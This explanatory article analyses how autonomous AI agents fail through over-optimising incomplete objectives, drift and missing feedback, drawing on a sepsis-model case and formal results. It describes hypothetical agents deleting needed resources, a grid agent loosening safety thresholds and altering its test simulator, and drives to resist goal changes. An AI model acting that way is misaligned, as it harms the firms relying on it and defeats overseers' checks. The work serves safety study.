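# How autonomous AI systems fail: over-optimisation, behavioural drift and the loss of corrective feedback

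## How does a general autonomous system differ from one built for a single task?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its situation, deciding what to do next and acting through tools, such as a web browser or a company's payment system. A single-task system has one fixed kind of input and one fixed kind of output, like a classifier that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour". A general autonomous agent chooses its own steps towards a broad goal and may work for hours or days before anyone checks on it. It can make the same mistakes as a classifier, but its freedom to act also allows three kinds of failure that matter much less for a classifier. It can pursue an incomplete objective too far, its behaviour can drift while it runs, and its errors can go unnoticed once people or automated checks stop correcting them.

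The word "agent" has no agreed definition, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out. The paper defines an agent broadly as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This covers a shop's chatbot that can look up an order number. It also covers systems that work on a single job for days or weeks, like those in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, an engineering article from November 2026.

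### The agent's cycle

Most of these systems run on the same cycle. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for power grids, vehicles and similar settings, divides it into four steps. The agent observes its surroundings, including the effects of its last action. It reasons about what to do. It acts by issuing a command or calling a tool. Then it updates its memory and repeats the cycle until it meets a stopping condition.

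Suppose a firm rents servers from a cloud provider for $200,000 a month. It gives an agent the login details, and its only instruction is to cut computing costs. The agent reads the provider's running charges and finds forty machines that have done almost nothing for a month. It concludes that they are left over from testing, deletes them, and records this in its memory. On its next pass, it reads the lower charges and its note, then looks for something else to cut.

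Such an agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model can work only from what fits into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. This includes the instruction, the charges, the note and the record of the agent's earlier commands. After a few hundred commands, the one-line instruction is a very small part of the text.

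That instruction is the agent's objective, meaning what people have told or trained it to bring about. In practice the agent tries to lower the bill, which is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want that is used as the objective. The firm also wants its website to stay up and its backups to work, but neither shows on the bill. These are left-out attributes, things people care about that the objective does not mention. Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy past the point where further gains in it make the real outcome worse. Here, the agent reaches that point when cutting another thousand dollars from the bill causes more than a thousand dollars' worth of harm.

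### Thermostats and timers

Corrective feedback is information about a system's results that reaches someone or something able to change its course, and leads them to change it. A thermostat is the standard example. It measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. If somebody opens a window in January, the temperature falls and the heating comes on. A heater on a timer that runs from six to eight every morning doesn't measure the room, so it runs for the same two hours when the window is open, and the room stays cold.

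Engineers call the thermostat a closed-loop system and the timer an open-loop system. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to a control textbook, defines a loop as closed when the connected systems influence each other in a cycle and open when something breaks that cycle.

Feedback can greatly reduce a system's error. Boyd's university lecture notes, *Feedback control systems*, describe an electric heater that has to hold a plate at 150°F in surroundings of 70°F. Each watt raises the plate's temperature by one degree, so a heater with no sensor supplies a constant 80 watts. If the surroundings are at 65°F instead, the plate settles at 145°F, which is 5°F too cold. With a sensor, the controller adds 10 watts for every degree by which the plate falls short. The error is then only 0.45°F, because feedback divides the original error by 1 + (1 × 10), or 11.

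Boyd also lists a drawback that matters a great deal for AI. A closed loop acts on whatever its sensor reports, even when the reading is wrong. If the thermometer on that plate reads 5°F too high, the heater with no sensor is unaffected. With the closed loop, by Boyd's equations, the plate ends up about 4.5°F too cold because the controller cuts the power to correct an error that doesn't exist.

An agent is also a closed loop, since it observes the effects of its actions, but it observes only some of them. The cost-cutting agent reads the charges on every pass, so it can adjust its actions according to their effect on the bill. It never measures the backups, so it gets no feedback about its effect on them.

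### An alarm for sepsis

A model used in hospitals to detect sepsis is a well-documented single-task system to compare with the cost-cutter. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the medical-record software used in many American hospitals, released a model that calculates a sepsis score between 0 and 100 from each patient's record several times an hour. Staff get an alert when the score rises above a chosen threshold.

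In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of this first version on their own hospital's records. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, reports that the records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, with sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity (the share of real cases that a test catches) of 33%. It also raised alerts on 18% of all stays, or roughly 7,000. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, reports that 12% of the alerts were correct.

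These numbers are bad, but a hospital could calculate them from its own records. Nobody could draw up the same table for the cost-cutter, because of how the two systems differ.

### Five differences

The two systems differ first in the range of actions they can take. The sepsis model can only output a number. A wrong number causes a needless alert or a missed one, and a hospital can plan for both. The cost-cutter can do anything its login permits, such as shrink a database, move backups to cheaper storage, rewrite code or email the supplier, and it can carry out many of these actions in a row. With 20 commands, a run of ten steps has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, about ten trillion. Most are harmless or pointless, but nobody can test them all in advance to find the harmful ones. Ten steps is an ordinary length. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about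 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, found that each instruction from a person set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

Somebody also has to fill in the details of the goal. Epic's developers did this before they shipped the sepsis model. They defined a case of sepsis by billing codes, and other people could examine that definition and dispute it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers calls the definition imprecise, but adds that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong; the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently.

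The instruction "cut our computing costs" doesn't specify how much to cut or whether a backup that no one has opened for a year counts as waste, so the agent decides as it works. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it), according to a model that read the transcripts. That is probably a sensible division of labour for a lot of programming. It is more worrying for the cost-cutting agent, because choosing which forty machines to delete is an execution decision, and most of the firm's unstated wishes affect that choice. The study covers only interactive sessions, so it leaves out runs with no person present.

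A system built for a single task can also be tested under the conditions in which it will be used. Epic built its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and hundreds of hospitals later installed it. That is a much wider range of settings than the model was built on, but each hospital can measure how well it works there. The hospital can run the model on last year's records, or let it compute scores for a month with the alerts switched off, and count how often it was right.

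The nearest equivalent for the cost-cutter is a practice copy of the firm's systems. The copy has no customers, and no engineer who starts a project on a machine that looked idle the day before. The mismatch between the copy and the real systems gets worse over long runs. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* treats changes in the world while the agent waits as a distinct design problem.

The two systems also differ in how a mistake affects the next step. If the sepsis model scores a patient too low at 2:00, it starts again from the patient's record at 2:15. The cost-cutter's mistakes carry over. If those forty machines were the firm's reserve for the Christmas rush, the reserve is gone, and the note in memory still describes them as leftovers from testing. Every later decision starts from that loss and that false record. Al-Refai and colleagues list both dangers: errors that accumulate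 over repeated passes and actions that nobody can undo. Errors don't have to accumulate, since a later step can also catch an earlier mistake. When the result is a lasting change in how the system behaves during operation that nobody asked for, it is called behavioural drift. Drift away from the assigned objective is called goal drift.

Irreversible actions are rare, but a small chance per action can become a large one over a long run. Using a model as the judge, Anthropic classed only 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million agent tool calls as irreversible. At that rate, a run of 100 actions has a 55% chance of including at least one. This calculation assumes that irreversible actions are spread randomly across runs, which they surely aren't, since some agents email customers all day and others never send an email.

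The last difference, and probably the most important for everything else, is whether anyone later compares each decision with a known outcome. A sepsis patient's record eventually shows that the patient had sepsis, which is how the Michigan team could count 1,709 misses and how hospitals can tell whether a replacement is any better. Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Their main measure was the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Depending on the site, this was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the old one. Corrective feedback is working here, but slowly, as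 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version as of August 2025.

The cost-cutter's deletions have no such record. If the firm never needs the forty machines, deleting them was right. If it loses a day's sales in December, somebody may or may not trace the loss to a command from September. Even researchers who try to measure outcomes tend to measure substitutes. Anthropic counted a coding session as a verified success if there was hard evidence such as passing tests or saved work, but acknowledged that it could not see whether anyone went on to use the code. Without a check on outcomes, a system can fail silently, meaning that it raises no error and looks successful to whoever is watching. The deletions could fail this way because they did lower the firm's bill.

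### Differences of degree

Single-task systems can also be complicated and unsafe. When COVID-19 reached American hospitals in 2020, the sepsis model was used on patients unlike any in its training data. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, between three weeks before each health system's first case and three weeks after, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong, and the remaining patients were sicker because hospitals had cancelled routine operations. But nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts to people who could turn them off, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

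The model also had a proxy problem. Doctors want a warning before they suspect sepsis themselves. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), which covers 77,000 patients, the first version ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 53% when the researchers kept only the scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. They think the model may have been picking up signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis.

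Even the "known outcome" is less reliable than it seems. In their test of the second version, Wong and colleagues counted a case only if the patient received cultures and antibiotics, so a patient who was never treated for sepsis would not count as a miss. Alerts can also prompt doctors to order the tests and drugs that later define a case, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to the new version, so this effect was probably small there, but a single-task system can still alter the data that people use to judge it.

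Many agents are not very autonomous. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners with deployed systems. It found that 68% of agents in production take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% depend mainly on human evaluation. An agent that can just look up orders and issue refunds of up to $50 can make only a few more kinds of mistakes than the sepsis model, and an accountant can check every refund.

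Those figures are about a year old, and the long runs have been getting longer. In Anthropic's coding tool, the longest 0.1% of stretches of unattended work went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed in the months before the study. It makes more sense to ask what a system's login allows it to do and how long it runs between checks than whether it counts as an agent.

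### How safety engineers describe a broken feedback path

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply to AI a vocabulary that safety engineers already used in other industries. On their account, a system becomes unsafe when whatever should keep it within safe limits loses control of it. In the simplest case, a controller makes a decision, an actuator carries it out, a controlled process responds, and a sensor reports back to the controller. When a thermostat heats a room, the thermostat is the controller and the room is the controlled process. In the case that Barrett and colleagues analyse, a human is the controller and the AI is the controlled process.

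The feedback from the process to the controller can be incorrect, missing or delayed. The firm with the cost-cutter could have all three problems at once. Its dashboard marks the backups as healthy because the backup job ran, although the files are corrupt. Nobody measures whether the website could cope with the Christmas rush. The finance department sees the bill only once a month, and an agent that takes one action every 30 seconds takes 86,400 actions in 30 days.

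A person who is too slow to react to an AI system has to predict what it will do, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that people can do this well when the system is fast and complex. Drawing on the work of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, they also warn that control decays when an organisation grows complacent after a period without accidents, or when people's understanding of the system falls out of date. They recommend regular audits to find this decay before it causes an accident. The paper identifies possible causes but does not estimate how often any of them occurs. Its worked example, an agent that monitors chats for bomb threats, is hypothetical, and the paper does not cover systems with several agents.

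One of the causes on the map can cause harm even when every sensor works. The controller believes the AI pursues goal X, but its training rewarded a slightly different goal X′, and the tests give the same results for both. For the firm, X might be "a cheaper system that still works" and X′ "a smaller bill". As long as there are idle machines left to switch off, both goals lead to the same commands.

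## What happens when a system optimises an objective that leaves things out?

Once the cost-cutting agent has switched off all the idle machines, it can save more only by cutting things the firm uses. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this situation mathematically and proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete objective eventually leaves people worse off than at the start, whichever attributes the objective leaves out.

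### The model

The model describes the world as a list of L attributes that people value, each measured by a number. For the firm, these might be the money it saves, the hours its website stays up, the state of its backups and its spare capacity for Christmas. More of an attribute is always better, and none can fall below its minimum. A utility function, U, combines all L numbers into one measure of how good the whole situation is for people.

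The agent has no access to U. It gets an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L.

Resources are also limited. A cost function, C, assigns a cost to every state of the world, and only states whose cost is within a fixed limit are possible. C rises with every attribute, so having more of any attribute uses up some of the limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume very little about how the agent works, and it doesn't have to be hostile or confused. They assume that it changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and that it eventually pushes the objective as high as the limit allows.

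Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality. Suppose it starts with 1 unit each of these and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 units of each. If the system carries on until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 each and the total is down to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plots, true utility also rises, levels off and then falls quickly, and it ends below its starting level for every pair of attributes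 they tried as the objective.

### Why left-out attributes fall to their minimum

By their Theorem 1, if the world converges to a final state, every left-out attribute is at its minimum in that state.

To prove this, suppose the agent has settled while security, which its objective leaves out, is still above its minimum. Lowering security slightly wouldn't change the agent's score, but it would free some resources, because every attribute takes resources to maintain. The agent could then use those resources to increase sales, which the objective does include, and score higher. So the original state wasn't the best one for the objective, and the agent can't have settled there. The same argument applies to every left-out attribute, so the agent settles only when all of them are at their minimum.

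This proof doesn't depend on what people want. The philosopher Neth, who examines the model closely in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), points out that the theorem therefore also covers a proxy that people don't value at all and use only because it tends to go along with something they do value.

For the same reason, Theorem 1 alone can't show that anybody is harmed. Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y, which can't add up to more than 5. True utility is x + 2y, but the objective is y alone. The agent puts everything into y, and x falls to its minimum, as the theorem predicts. This is also the best outcome for people, because a unit of y is always worth twice as much to them as a unit of x. Optimisation does harm when people lose more from the reduction in the left-out attributes than they gain from the increase in the others. This can happen from the first step, or only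 after the left-out attributes have begun to run out.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which such harm is certain, provided that a left-out attribute can fall far enough. The condition concerns the states that the resource limit allows, ignoring the attributes' minimums. For any level of utility, however low, the set of these states that are at least that good must be compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch off to infinity. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Neth's example with x and y fails this condition because you can keep lowering x and raising y, and utility keeps going up.

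If the condition holds, optimisation can do unlimited damage. For any level of utility, however low, the agent will eventually take utility below it if an attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough. If the condition fails, an agent can optimise at least one incomplete objective as far as possible without this happening.

The argument for the harmful half resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among the states at least as good as the chosen level, one has the highest score on the objective. If the minimum of a left-out attribute is low enough, the agent can reduce that attribute a bit further from there and raise its score again. So the highest scores all lie outside the set of acceptable states, and an agent that keeps raising its score has to leave that set.

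Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a common situation in which the condition holds. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility people gain from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the resources needed for an extra unit never fall close to zero. Falling sensitivity is familiar from everyday cases, such as a company whose first security engineer is worth much more to it than its fortieth.

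### A hundred units of staff time

Suppose an agent divides 100 units of staff time among sales, delivery speed, security and upkeep. The true value of an allocation is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the four amounts, so doubling any amount adds 1. The agent's objective includes only sales and delivery speed. The firm starts with too much time on security and upkeep, and the agent moves time from these to sales and delivery speed step by step.

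| Sales | Delivery speed | Security | Upkeep | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 6.6 | 17.3 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 9.3 | 18.6 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10.6 | 17.3 |
| 49 | 49 | 1 | 1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 49.9 | 49.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 4.6 |

At first the agent does what the firm would want. In the first row, moving one unit from security to sales adds 0.14 to the value of sales and takes only 0.04 from the value of security. At the even split, the gain and the loss are equal. By the third row, the gain is 0.04 and the loss is 0.15, and true value is back to its starting level. From there to the last row, the objective rises by only 0.6 while true value falls by 12.6.

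Anyone watching only the objective would see four improvements in a row, each smaller than the last. They might well conclude, correctly, that the agent was running out of useful things to do, but they would have no reason to stop it.

The example illustrates Theorem 2 but does not strictly meet its assumptions. The theorem requires a utility function defined for all amounts, including negative ones, whereas the example uses logarithms, which are defined only for positive numbers. The example still behaves as the theorem describes. As security and upkeep approach zero, true value falls without limit, while the objective can never rise above 11.3.

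### Floors

The damage in the last two rows depends on the agent being able to take almost everything from security and upkeep. Suppose a contract obliges the firm to spend at least 20 units on each. The agent then stops at 30, 30, 20 and 20, with a true value of 18.5, so the firm is better off than at the start even though the agent's objective leaves out half of what the firm cares about. With a minimum of 10 the firm breaks even, and with a lower minimum it loses.

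Neth makes this objection to Theorem 2 in general. The theorem shows that optimisation would be harmful if the minimums were low enough, but in a real case they may not be. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. This exclusion seems wrong, since an incomplete objective can surely do harm even if there is a worst possible outcome.

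Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It requires that some left-out attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. By Theorem 1, an agent that settles takes the attribute to its minimum, so when the condition holds, people must end up worse off than they started. In the staff-time example with a floor of one unit, the firm's best option with security at the floor is to split the other 99 units evenly, which gives 15.1. That is below the starting value of 17.3, so the condition holds and the loss is certain. With a floor of 10, the best possible value with security at the floor is 18.0, so the condition fails and a loss is not guaranteed.

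I'd be hard to find a firm that couldn't answer the question behind this condition.

The firm would be worse off with no working backups, however low its bill fell, and we can see this without specifying a utility function.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The agent in these examples measures its objective perfectly, but real measures contain errors and can fail in other ways once someone starts to optimise them. The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and people usually quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect, which often occur together.

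Regressional effects come from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate probably isn't the best, because selecting for height also selects for whatever makes height differ from skill. Suppose a test score is the sum of skill and an independent random error, both normally distributed with equal variance. Someone who scores 3 points above average then has an expected skill only 1.5 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the easiest to allow for, since a statistician who knows the size of the errors can correct the estimate.

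*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on the tail of the gap between the goal and the measure, meaning how often very large gaps occur. The paper separates a weak form of the law, where over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. If the cost-cutter ranks 1,000 possible changes by their forecast savings and every forecast is off by a few per cent, the change at the top of the list is still a good one. But if a misplaced decimal point makes one forecast a hundred times too high, that change will probably come top, even though its real saving may be ordinary. An agent that searches through more options will find more of these errors.

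Extremal effects occur when optimisation pushes the world out of the range in which anyone checked the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the usual relation between its readings and storm damage no longer holds at the top of the scale. The staff-time example is closest to this kind of effect. The objective and true value both rise between the first row and the second, so a test confined to that range would have revealed no problem with the objective.

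In a causal Goodhart effect, the measure is correlated with the goal, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with a model that grades written answers. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the grader may learn to give higher marks for length. Optimising for its marks then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

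Adversarial effects need a second party with goals of its own. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) gives the example of electricity markets in which a program sets output and prices by known rules. A company that owns power plants or lines can time its maintenance to move prices in its favour, which Enron did legally. Similarly, a supplier that noticed the cost-cutting agent compared only monthly prices could move its charges into set-up fees.

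### Objectives that include everything

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewriting an objective to list every attribute isn't enough if the new objective gets the trade-offs between them wrong.

A state is efficient if increasing any attribute means reducing another. Cross and colleagues proved that, when the set of possible states is bounded, for any efficient state there is an objective that includes every attribute, always rewards more of each, and still leads a powerful enough optimiser to that state. If some efficient states are terrible, then some objectives that look complete lead to terrible outcomes. In one of their examples, a restaurant agent's objective includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. If the objective weights the two wrongly, the agent buys the cheapest ingredients and gives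 up satisfaction completely.

The staff-time example works the same way. If the agent's objective includes all four attributes but weights their logarithms 49, 49, 1 and 1, the best division for that objective is exactly 49, 49, 1 and 1 units, with a true value of 11.2. The firm loses as much as in the fourth row of the table, even though the objective includes everything the firm cares about.

Cross and colleagues also asked whether testing could catch a bad objective before deployment. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent gives the first three the same ratings as people do, but rates the crash 1. A test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings would pass this agent, which would then cause a crash. More generally, in a world with finitely many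 states, none of which people rate as perfect, a disastrous objective can pass any test that allows even one disagreement. With 40 switches, there are about a trillion settings to check. In their model of a continuous world, a disastrous objective can pass however strict the test is, because it can match human values everywhere except in a tiny region around the worst state.

These proofs show that bad objectives exist, but the paper acknowledges that they don't show how likely training is to produce one. It would be strange for training to accidentally produce an objective that matches human values everywhere except for a narrow spike at the worst possible state. The result about trade-offs is more worrying because nobody knows the correct exchange rate between, say, security and sales, so designers will get it wrong even if they do nothing unusual.

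### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses the problem by counting bits. It studies an agent that knows its environment and chooses the best policy for an objective that scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

They define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, which is probably much worse. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these levels. On this account, an agent has to be competent to do much damage.

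Their main theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the outcome for which this chance is highest. D equals t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)), where t is the safety threshold and b is roughly the value that people get from an agent with a random objective. D grows as b approaches zero.

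The division by p is there because the objective has to identify a second safe outcome, a third and so on, in case the first turns out to be unattainable. If only one outcome in a billion is attainable, the agent needs about a billion choices before it can expect to find one that works.

The paper applies this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and passing scores on regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so the code still passes. The designers could easily fix either problem once they knew about it, but they can't list all such problems in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for this agent might take terabytes of data, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions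 of outcomes.

That estimate is sensitive to how rare safe outcomes are. If t is 0.5, b is one in a million and p is one in a billion, then D is about 9 bits and the theorem requires at least 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes. Language models train on thousands of times as much text, although only some of it bears on what people value. For the requirement to reach terabytes, b has to be almost unimaginably small. It could be that small, because an outcome here is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and nearly every random string of that length is gibberish. But the theorem doesn't establish which figure is right for a real agent.

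The theorem also assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. This is false for people, who can judge most new situations by their similarity to old ones. Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, which groups similar outcomes and gives each group a single value. They argue that the amount of information required is still very large if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Both theorems also assume that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to how much people value it.

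### What the argument takes for granted

All these results concern an agent that optimises with almost no limit. Theorem 1 describes where the process ends but not how long it takes, and Neth notes that saying more would require further assumptions about the path the agent follows. In the staff-time example, an agent that ran out of time around the second row would have been a great success. A real agent has a limited budget and is allowed to take only some actions. Whether it gets past the turning point depends on those limits as well as on its objective.

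These results also depend on the objective staying the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can avoid the loss by continuing to update the objective, if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond.

The assumption I would expect to fail most often in practice is

 that every attribute competes with every other. In the model, taking resources away from security always leaves more for sales. At a real firm, a serious security breach drives customers away, so an agent that maximises sales over a long enough period has a reason to keep some security. That protects the firm only up to a point, because the agent will spend on security only as much as pays off in sales. It will also do nothing for attributes with no effect on sales, such as the privacy of former customers. Slack matters too. When the cost-cutter switches off a machine that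 really is idle, nobody loses anything, and the model's trade-offs begin only when the slack is gone.

How well the mathematics describes current systems is also debatable, because developers usually train them for a limited time and then deploy them with their parameters fixed. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system isn't explicitly optimising anything once it is in use, though it may behave as if it were. Experiments on language models can test whether the rise and fall in the table occurs in practice. No such test exists for the most extreme outcomes, and *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cautions that existing papers on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, don't address which models would be informative about those outcomes.

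### Holding the left-out attributes constant

If the harm comes from taking resources away from left-out attributes, one remedy is to forbid the agent to change those attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model (Proposition 2). If the objective equals true utility whenever the left-out attributes keep their starting values, and the agent visits only states where they do, then every gain in the objective is an equal gain in true utility.

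The drawback is that the agent may have very little left to do. In the staff-time example, holding security and upkeep at 40 units each leaves 20 units for sales and delivery speed. The agent already divides those evenly, so it can't improve anything. The firm avoids the fall to 4.6, but it also gives up the rise from 17.3 to 18.6, which came entirely from moving time out of security and upkeep.

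The rule is also hard to enforce. To hold an attribute constant, somebody has to know that it matters and be able to measure it, and if the firm could do that for every attribute, it could have put them all in the objective. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by penalising any large change to the state of the world. They then don't have to list the attributes, but they do have to decide what counts as a large change. A simple measure might give the same score to deleting forty idle machines and deleting forty machines that hold the only copy of the backups.

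### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

Another approach is to limit how hard the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues proved a theorem that supports this, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They add a penalty to the agent's objective for straying from a harmless starting policy, and a single setting controls how much weight the objective has relative to the penalty. However little information the designers can supply about people's preferences, some combination of objective and setting makes the agent do better than the harmless policy. The theorem requires only that some of the equally harmless starting policies may turn out better than others. It doesn't provide a way to find the right setting, which is the difficult part. Developers of language models already use similar methods, such as keeping a model close to its original version during later training or stopping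 the training early.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, a design with a more definite guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, illustrates the problem with an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. *When to use quantilization* explains that a quantiliser ranks actions from a base distribution by their expected score on the objective, then picks at random from the best fraction, q. It would therefore not look for the single most profitable trade.

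Suppose the base is 1,000 commands that the firm's engineers might ordinarily give, all equally likely. One of them would cause a million dollars of damage that the objective doesn't count. An engineer who picked a command at random would cause an expected loss of $1,000. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top-scoring 1% chooses among ten commands. If the harmful command is one of the ten, it has a one in ten chance of being picked, and the expected loss is $100,000. If it isn't, the loss is zero. An agent that always took the top-scoring command would cause the full million dollars of damage if the harmful command ranked first.

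By the same arithmetic, choosing from the best fraction q makes any one action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the ordinary level, whatever the hidden costs are, as long as none of them is actually a benefit. Raising q to 10% lowers the limit in the example to $10,000, but it also lowers the average score of the chosen commands.

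This guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* argues that people may forget to mention some possible failures in an objective, but they shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. If engineers rarely delete a machine without asking around, a quantiliser that copies their habits will rarely do so either. If the base is random commands, or commands from engineers who are careless about backups, ten times the ordinary harm could be a disaster. If every high-scoring command is harmful, choosing among them at random doesn't help.

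A quantiliser that draws on ordinary human actions will also very rarely try something that no human would have thought of. This is a drawback because, as Marklund and colleagues point out, people want very capable AI partly so that it can do things nobody knows how to do, such as curing a disease.

The guarantee weakens further over long runs. Suppose the agent picks each of ten commands from the top 10%. Any particular sequence of ten can then be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under ordinary behaviour, so there is almost no useful limit on a harm that requires all ten steps, each harmless on its own. If each step instead does its own separate harm, the total stays within ten times the ordinary level. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses a similar independence assumption to extend quantilisation to sequences of decisions, and gives an efficient way to compute the policy. The assumption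 is doubtful for the cost-cutter. Deleting the spare machines in September and moving the backups to slower storage in October might each be harmless, but together they could leave the firm unable to recover from a failure in December.

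## Do systems with different goals converge on the same intermediate goals?

An agent that cuts a firm's computing bill and an agent that writes its sales emails will both get more done if their logins keep working, they have plenty of computing power and nobody switches them off. Goals like these, which an agent pursues only because they help it reach another goal, are called instrumental goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same few instrumental goals.

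*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that persist unless someone explicitly counteracts them. They include drives to improve themselves, to protect themselves from harm, to acquire resources and to stop anyone changing their goals. The last one is the least obvious. Suppose the firm wants to rewrite its cost-cutting agent so that it looks after customers instead. The agent would cut fewer costs after the rewrite, so the rewrite is a loss by its present goal. Omohundro also allowed for exceptional systems that would want their goals changed.

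The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in 2012. He argued that achieving some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

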